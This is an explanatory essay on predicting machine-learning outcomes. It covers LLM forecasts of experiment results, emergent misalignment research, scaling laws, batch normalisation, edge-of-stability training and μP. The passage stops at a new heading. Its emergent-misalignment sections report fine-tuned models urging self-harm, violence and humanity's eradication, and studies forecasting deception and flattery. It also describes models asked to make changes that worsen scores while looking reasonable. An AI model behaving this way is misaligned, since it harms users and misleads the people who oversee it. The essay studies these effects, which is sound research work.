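A researcher choosing among many ideas needs to know roughly how much each would help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to estimate this. They chose eight small tasks from past data-science competitions, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares, and started each from a middling solution. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to these solutions, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. No run could last more than 15 minutes. Dropping failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes to analyse.

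Five models then predicted the new score for each change. Each model received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edits. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
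| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 0.21 | 69% |

All five models predicted the direction of the change more accurately than someone who always predicted a decline. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so that person would have been right at most 57% of the time.

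R² measures how closely the predictions follow the outcomes. On a graph of each idea's predicted change against its actual change, R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that a fitted straight line accounts for. It is 0 if predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 if every point lies on the line, even if all the predictions are half the correct size. R² equals the square of the correlation r, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7.

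The third column of the table comes from a simple model in which predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. An idea whose prediction is z above average has an expected outcome r·z above average, where r = √R². Among 100 ideas, the highest prediction and the best outcome are each typically about 2.5 above average. With r = 0.7, the idea that the forecaster ranks first should have an outcome about 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 above average, or 0.7 times the best outcome. This ratio equals r for any number of ideas.

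This 70% is a share of the distance between the average idea and the best one. If the average idea does harm, the idea that the forecaster ranks highest may improve little on the existing solution. The real outcomes also don't follow a bell curve very well, since most lie near zero and a few are very large. A forecaster could therefore misjudge the ideas that matter most. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights in the dog-breed program's starting classifier ten times stronger, a change it expected to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

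Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. The table gives the slope of the fitted line. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of +2σ went with a prediction of about +1.2σ. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should also underestimate large changes. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a student who could read fluently at age four. People tend to guess that her university grades are equally exceptional. Early reading is only a weak sign of later grades, so a sensible guess would be closer to average.

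The models tended to predict larger changes than actually occurred, so they were not too cautious. If actual changes averaged exactly what a forecaster predicted, the slope of the fitted line would equal R². For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49, but the slope was 0.61. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.8. A user should therefore expect an improvement of about 0.8σ when Opus 5.5 predicts 1σ. The ratio is between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models, so a user who picks ideas by their predicted gains will usually get somewhat smaller gains than predicted.

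Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for classifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so one or two extreme outcomes can change these figures a lot. The strongest models predicted more accurately when they reasoned for longer. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

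Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of what the models failed to predict may be random variation between runs. In a separate check, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them, which suggests that outcomes depend mostly on the idea. The tasks are also much smaller than training a language model. Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold best for short runs with a clear score, so the models may well have predicted these outcomes better than they would predict those of large training runs.

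### A result that surprised researchers

Researchers have less to go on when they try to predict a kind of behaviour that nobody has observed before than when they face a familiar problem, such as choosing between training methods. The standard example is from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. They expected nothing unusual outside programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to the training examples.

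Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. His team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the result without telling them that there was a surprise, and the participants did not expect it. Kahneman and Klein's second condition explains why expertise would have been little help, since nobody had a record of similar experiments to learn from.

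Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks, and with examples of unpopular taste in art and music. Its cause is still disputed, and Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate, the model may respond to intentions it infers from the data, or something about the training process may produce broad changes more readily than narrow ones. The evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of data and models, so we cannot use the existing experiments to choose between them.

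A forecast also needs a definite outcome, and emergent misalignment has been hard to define consistently. Most teams have a language model grade the answers to a few dozen questions or fewer, and the measured rate depends on the questions, grader and threshold. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a grader may mistake its errors for misalignment. Domingues and colleagues count an increase in bad behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it appears on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning and is not due to a loss of ability. They measured eight behaviours separately with 3,202 test items and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

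Small details of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that seemed to recover almost immediately when given a few examples of good behaviour. Most of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Someone whose intuition came from the first result would have thought the problem was easy to fix.

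### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. They fed the original model the prompts from the fine-tuning data, recorded its activations in a middle layer, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data. They then measured the distance of each of 822 test prompts from this centre as one minus the cosine similarity. Another model graded the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

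Prompts closer to the centre got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning.

The figure probably overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within bins of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, and they show the layer with the best correlation. A simpler property, how open-ended the prompt is, may also explain part of the result, because an open-ended prompt leaves more room for a bad answer. Prompts near the centre were more open-ended in every dataset except the insecure code, one of the four.

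Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, forecast scores for individual questions. They fitted a formula to the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning and tested it on questions they had left out. The formula accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well-behaved the answers were after fine-tuning. They could fit it only with scores from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Both studies are about where misalignment will show up, but a developer would first want to know whether a new dataset will cause it at all.

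Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked AI systems for more than 5,000 forecasts about fine-tuning. For each forecast, they named a model, a dataset and a type of misconduct, such as deception or flattery, and asked for the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make the misconduct significantly more common. To find the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 types of misconduct. They counted an increase only if it was significant and also larger than the change they saw after harmless fine-tuning. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

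AUROC, the measure used to score the forecasts, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misconduct increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading models, given a prompt that described the case and included 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When the model about to be fine-tuned made the forecast, it scored 0.448, so models showed no special insight into their own future behaviour.

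Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the judgement. One AI model searches the dataset for bad patterns and writes a report, and another rates how strongly the data push towards each type of misconduct. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability, then combines four numbers:

- how often this type of misconduct increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
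- the rating for this type of misconduct
- the highest rating for any type
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. The formula depends mostly on the highest rating for any type, which fits the idea that some datasets push a model towards bad behaviour in general.

The accuracy of the forecasts depended on the formula as well as the reading. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it choose a probability, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula did, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 and the formula scored 0.134. Misconduct increased in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time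 would have scored about 0.17.

Psychologists found long ago that simple formulas often predict as well as experts or better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the two. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In one experiment, formulas fitted to clinicians' own past diagnoses were almost always more accurate than those clinicians on new cases. Formulas are more consistent than people, who weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next, and this advantage is largest when each piece of evidence is weak.

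The forecasts have so far been less useful for preventing misalignment. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspect examples from a real set of training conversations. On multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested showed less misconduct after training on the filtered set than after training on the full set. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to open-ended conversation. All the experiments used datasets of only about 1,000 examples, and none used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that developers rely on heavily.

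Every question in this test also names the misconduct to look for. In 2025, the hard part was thinking to ask whether training on insecure code would make a model hostile to humanity. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues met this difficulty in *Training model to predict its own generalization*, where they trained models to predict how they would answer after fine-tuning. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict the emergent misalignment caused by bad advice. But they concede that such misalignment is no longer very surprising, because anyone who has seen a few examples can guess the rest. They looked for cases that a person could not guess, including several that others had reported in larger models. None of their own models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, reproduced the surprising behaviour, so they could not test the method on such cases.

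## From trial and error to laws that predict

Researchers who can't predict which change will help can try many changes and keep the ones that work. Most of the methods behind today's language models came about this way. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher, told MIT Technology Review that she had assumed scientists build models from theories and was surprised to learn otherwise. In the same article, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin compared the field's recipes to alchemy. People add one trick after another, and some of the tricks probably don't matter.

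Trial and error suits neural networks because small experiments give fast, clear feedback. Researchers also agreed on benchmark tasks, so one group could quickly check whether another group's trick worked. Simon and colleagues credit much of the last decade's progress to this approach. Theory offered less guidance, because its cleanest guarantees were for simple models whose loss has a single valley.

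The result is a set of recipes that work, though nobody can fully explain their ingredients. One current example is Delphi, a family of open language models from the Marin project. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the published description of one of these models, lists SwiGLU, a component that multiplies two transformed copies of a vector together. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU in 2020, offered no explanation for its success and jokingly attributed it to "divine benevolence".

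Other ingredients came with explanations that sounded right. Experiments later overturned some of these, including two that most of the field had accepted.

### More parameters than examples

Statisticians have traditionally warned against models with more parameters than training examples. On a chart of noisy data, a wiggly line can pass through every dot and still predict new dots badly. This is called overfitting. Textbooks taught that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises.

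In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang of MIT and colleagues at Google Brain tested how much neural networks can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but it scored about 10% on new ones, which is chance. With the correct labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training but scored about 86% on new photographs.

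The two runs had the same architecture, number of parameters and training error, so none of these can explain why only one generalised. An explanation has to involve the data, or which of the many possible solutions training finds. Theorists therefore needed more than a count of parameters to prove guarantees on generalisation.

Belkin and his colleagues then found in 2018 that the textbook curve can be incomplete. As some models grow, their error falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Ordinary linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples with independent bell-curve inputs, the answers contain random noise with variance 1, and we fit p parameters. If p is larger than n, many settings fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest parameter vector among them. On average, the noise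 adds this much to the squared error on new data:

p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

For 100 examples, the error from noise is about 1 with 50 parameters, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 with 200, and 0.11 with 1,000. When p is close to n, the model has barely enough parameters to pass through every noisy point, and doing so usually takes very large parameter values. When p is much larger, the fit can spread the noise thinly over many parameters. These figures leave out the error from missing part of the true pattern, which can grow with p, so whether the largest model is best depends on the data.

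Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, and her colleagues argue that double descent is an illusion created by using the number of parameters to measure complexity. The regression example gives their view some support, because past the peak the parameter vector gets shorter as parameters are added, so the larger models are simpler by that measure. Researchers still disagree about how much of classical statistics needs revising. Either way, the number of parameters alone does not determine how badly a network overfits. The old warning still applies when developers reuse a small dataset many times, since a larger network can then do worse on new text.

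### Why batch normalisation works

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015. A network trains on examples in batches. For each activation, the method computes the average and spread over the current batch, subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Two trained parameters then rescale the result. Networks with this step trained faster and could use higher learning rates, so the method spread quickly.

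Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed an explanation for why batch normalisation worked. While one layer is learning, the layers before it are changing too, so the distribution of its inputs keeps shifting and it has to keep readjusting. They called this change in distribution internal covariate shift, and thought that batch normalisation helped by reducing it.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2018 by putting the shift back. Right after normalisation, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it. The researchers also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalisation did not reduce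 this change, and sometimes increased it.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother, so the gradient remains reliable over a longer step. They supported this with measurements and with theorems about a simplified setting. Other researchers have since offered further explanations, for example that normalisation separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. No one yet has a complete explanation for realistic networks. Most large language models now use related methods that rescale each token's vector independently of the batch. Delphi uses one of these, called RMSNorm.

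The method worked for engineers even though they believed the wrong explanation for it. But someone who tried to design a better method by reducing internal covariate shift would have been working on the wrong problem.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

The effect of a single trick is hard to predict, but a network's average loss is much easier. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls along smooth curves as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

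L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal model, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by using a finite network, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. The other four letters are constants that, like E, have to be fitted to measurements.

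Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, should have been about a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much text. They then trained such a model, called Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation. We can compare the two models using the constants E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which come from a later correction of the original fit.

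| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of finite size, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Cost of finite data, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra data lowers the loss by more. To find the best split, suppose we increase N by 1% and reduce D by 1%, which leaves the budget unchanged. The size term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. The split is best when these changes cancel, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, which means it was too large for its data. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every budget, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness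 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. With these constants, the ratio is about 20.

By the same formula, a well-balanced model could match Gopher with about half of Gopher's computing power, so the difference in loss matters more than its size suggests. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks. This was a proper test of the law, because Hoffmann and colleagues made their prediction before training Chinchilla.

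It also corrected an earlier law by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers to make the model 5.5 times as large for every tenfold increase in computing power, but to use only 1.8 times as much text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, part of the error came from the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run and taken the loss partway through as an estimate of the result of shorter training. A run with a schedule of the right length would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked worse than it was. The curves were smooth and the formula fitted them well, but the advice was wrong, and the developers of several large models followed it.

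### How far to trust the fitted curve

The Delphi models provide a more recent test. Before its largest training run, the Marin team published a forecast of the final loss, based on runs that needed about 300 times less computing power. According to the Marin Community, the 25-billion-parameter model's final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

Not all forecasts are this accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, more than eight times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts large runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grows.

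Part of the problem is the fitting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula did not fit these points. Hoffmann's team confirmed that this was because their fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's two other methods agreed with that figure. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

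Even a well-run fit can leave the forecast uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four sets of published training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The computing power needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Poor optimisation caused some of this spread, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

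These results are compatible with Delphi's success because even a small reduction in loss takes much more computing power. With the constants above, reducing Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about 2.1 times the computing power, and reducing it by 3% would take about 14 times. Someone could therefore forecast the loss to within a few percent and still be badly wrong about the computing power needed to reach a target loss.

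The Delphi runs also all followed one recipe, with the same architecture and rules for setting the learning rate. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that when developers scale a family of models consistently, the entire loss curves of different-sized models match after a simple rescaling. Changing the recipe can change a scaling law's constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

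### From the loss to particular abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a user may care about only one ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale while the average loss falls smoothly.

Scoring can also hide gradual progress. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. Someone who recorded only correct answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Benchmark scores for the Delphi models stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve. The Marin team therefore forecasts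 the probabilities and then converts them into scores with a curve fitted to other models.

This helps only if someone has already chosen the task, so it would not have revealed a surprise like emergent misalignment.

### Deriving the exponents

The constants in a scaling law come from fitting, and Simon and colleagues note that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for one case, where the amount of data is the only limit on performance.

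Words far apart in a text are only weakly related. If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−r), a model can detect it only when n^(−r) is larger than the random noise in an estimate from P training tokens, which is about P^(−1/2). The greatest useful distance is therefore about P^(1/(2r)), so a model trained on more data can use more context.

They then ask how much the extra context helps. Suppose a perfect predictor that sees n previous tokens has a loss about n^(−s) above its final value. If we substitute the greatest useful distance for n, the excess loss falls as P^(−s/(2r)). The scaling law's exponent, s/(2r), therefore depends only on the text.

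For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were r = 0.88 and s = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Doubling the data should remove about 12% of the excess loss. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The loss curves of small transformers trained on these texts matched both predictions within the margins of error.

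The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this assumption held in their experiments, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. They also needed trained models to measure s, because nobody can count every possible context. The useful context in their tests was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

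The exponent for model size needs a separate theory. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives this exponent for a toy model that predicts each token from only the previous one and represents tokens by fixed random vectors. The predicted curves closely match experiments with this model on real text, but a language model uses more than the previous token and learns its token vectors.

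### Training at the edge of stability

The loss surface of a large network is far too complicated to map, but its largest curvature often follows a simple rule. We can derive the rule from a loss with one parameter, L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

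Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a is less than 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, so x gets closer to the minimum. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further from it each time.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. Each step multiplies x's displacement from the minimum by a factor of 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.09 the factor is −0.8, and after ten steps x is at 11% of its starting distance. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and x is 6.2 times as far away as it started after ten steps and about 9,100 times as far after 50. With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each of the Hessian's perpendicular directions. The largest curvature, called the sharpness,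 therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable at a given learning rate.

Standard optimisation theory assumes that the learning rate η is small enough for the sharpness to stay below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained real networks using all the training data at every step, and found that the sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping 2/η above that value would require a learning rate below 0.0009.

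In another experiment they used a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness reached it, the parameters began to swing back and forth across the steepest valley, as the calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. But the network did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss moved up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches. When they reduced the learning rate to 2/300, the sharpness began rising again and stopped at about 300.

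A loss with two parameters shows what can prevent divergence. Let L = ½a(y)x², where x is the position across a valley and y is the position along it. The curvature across the valley is a(y), and the gradient along it is ½a′(y)x². Gradient descent moves y against this gradient, which changes the curvature by about −½η·a′(y)²·x². This change is never positive, so swings across the valley push the parameters towards places where the valley is wider, and larger swings push harder. Simon and colleagues describe a more general version of this argument, by Alex Damian and colleagues, which makes quantitative predictions that closely match experiments.

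It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it does in deep networks without nonlinear functions, but they have not proved it for realistic networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises only under certain conditions, which depend on its initial value and the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks.

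Language models also train differently from these networks. Each step uses a small batch of the data, so the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) instead uses the curvature along the direction of the batch's own step. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter and averages recent gradients. This changes both the relevant curvature and the threshold. At a common setting of the averaging, the threshold is 19 times 2/η, before a small correction for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

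Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation, so most studies have used networks with about 10 million parameters. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, instead measured how much they could lengthen the next training step before the loss increased, which usually required only five or six evaluations of the loss. In small GPT-style models, this measure followed the sharpness closely. It also rose during the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at that scale. The evidence about the exact threshold is weaker, because the method measures curvature only in the direction of the training step.

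### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but can't afford to on a large one. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so the value found on the small model is too high for the large one. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules that corrects for width.

The main idea comes from counting the terms in a sum. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies n inputs, each of size about 1, by n weights and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so most of the positive and negative terms cancel, and the sum is about √n times the size of one weight. Weights of size 1/√n therefore keep the size of the sum near 1 at any width n.

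A training step moves each weight in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Under Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η, so the sum over n inputs can change by about nη. With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 1. With 10,000 inputs and the same learning rate, it is about 10, which is likely to ruin training. Dividing the learning rate by 10 brings the change back to about 1. For layers like this one, μP therefore makes the learning rate proportional to 1/n.

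To find the rules for every layer, theorists let the network's width n grow to infinity and work out which settings keep the activations from exploding and the training from stopping. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that the remaining choices lead to two kinds of behaviour. In the "lazy" kind, the activations barely change during training, but many tiny changes add up to a different output. In the "rich" kind, the activations change noticeably, so the network can learn new features. The main difference is that the last layer's output is scaled by 1/√n in the lazy case and by 1/n in the rich one. μP is the rich choice in which every layer learns as much as it can without becoming unstable.

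In experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate for transformers falls with width under the usual settings but hardly changes under μP. Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once, and the large model beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

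The theory only partly explains this success. The proof covers the limit as width goes to infinity, but developers need the best learning rate to settle at widths of a few hundred or a few thousand, and the proof doesn't establish how quickly it settles. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few properties of the weights settle quickly and largely determine the best settings, but they describe these results as first steps.

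Developers also change a network's depth and how long it trains. The two ways to take depth to infinity lead to different behaviour in transformers, and it isn't yet clear which matters more in practice. Longer training needs its own correction. The Delphi recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 600 billion tokens, that reduces the learning rate to about a fifth. The exponent can't be derived from the width argument. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested several formulas for how the loss depends on such settings across model sizes, and none captured the full pattern.

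### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, rather than individual weights. They point out that Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases also began as patterns in measurements, which physicists explained later.

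Much of this programme depends on an assumption they call the Discretization Hypothesis, which is that a real network is a coarse approximation to an infinitely large one. Weather forecasters make a similar approximation when they divide the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid brings the calculation closer to the continuous equations. If the hypothesis is right, the term A/N^α in the scaling law is an approximation error that shrinks as the network grows. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved the hypothesis, or even stated it precisely. They would consider it false if finite size turned out to give networks a general advantage that was unavailable in any other way.

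The history of infinite-width theory shows one way this could go wrong. Theorists first solved the lazy limit. The mathematics was exact, but it described networks that don't learn features, unlike real ones. Theorists fixed this by taking a different limit. The order of the limits can matter too. An infinitely large network can fit a fixed amount of data exactly, and shows none of the dependence on model size that scaling laws describe, so theorists have to let the data and the network grow together. The success of one limit doesn't show that every important property of a finite network has an infinite counterpart.

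Simon and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that the successful systems are recent, that experiments are now much easier, and that other sciences also took decades. Another objection is that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account will take a long time, but point out that partial theories such as μP are already useful. A third objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead, and they answer that it needs both. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents support this answer, because they are derived from the text but apply only to networks that learn in a certain way.

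Some critics expect AI to understand itself before people do, which would make the effort pointless. Simon and colleagues think people and AI systems are more likely to make the breakthroughs together. That forecast could be wrong, but their other reply does not depend on it. They argue that people who have to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

### Gas molecules and single weights

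Having a huge number of parts does not by itself make a system impossible to understand. An engine contains around 10^23 gas molecules, and engineers predict its behaviour without following any of them. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, by assuming infinitely many molecules, and it works well for a real container of gas. These examples answer a common argument against ever understanding large models, which is that nobody can make sense of 175 billion numbers.

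The gas law works because the molecules are interchangeable and each contributes very little. If a quantity is an average of N independent contributions, its random variation is about 1/√N that of a single contribution. For 10^23 molecules, that is about 3 parts in a trillion. For 175 billion independent weights, it would be about 2 parts in a million, but trained weights are not independent, and some matter far more than others. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could destroy its ability to produce sensible text.

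Defenders of the comparison reply that a network would be hard to train if it were extremely sensitive to most of its weights. The edge of stability makes part of this reply precise. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness stays near 200, and the curvature along any single weight can't exceed the sharpness. Near a minimum, changing one weight by 0.001 therefore raises the loss by at most about 0.0001. But setting a large weight to zero is a large change, so the curvature doesn't limit its effect, and a network that is stable under the small steps of training can still depend heavily on one weight.

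Researchers can at least find and change such weights, which physicists can't do with single molecules in a gas. A scaling law can also hold despite these weights, because it predicts the average loss of an intact network, not the loss after someone removes a part.

A further objection is that laws about width and learning rates hold for almost any data, so they can't explain what a model learns from meaningful text but not from gibberish. This is a fair criticism of the lazy limit. In the rich limit, the data do affect what the network learns, but the theory takes their distribution as given and doesn't explain what the text means. Also, chemists get predictable products by controlling the conditions of a reaction, whereas people use language models in situations nobody has tested.

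Simon and colleagues accept this limit on their programme. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They place mechanistic interpretability between the two. This field tries to identify the features and computations inside a trained network, and they doubt that equations alone can describe what those features mean. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

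## Testing claims about what a model represents inside

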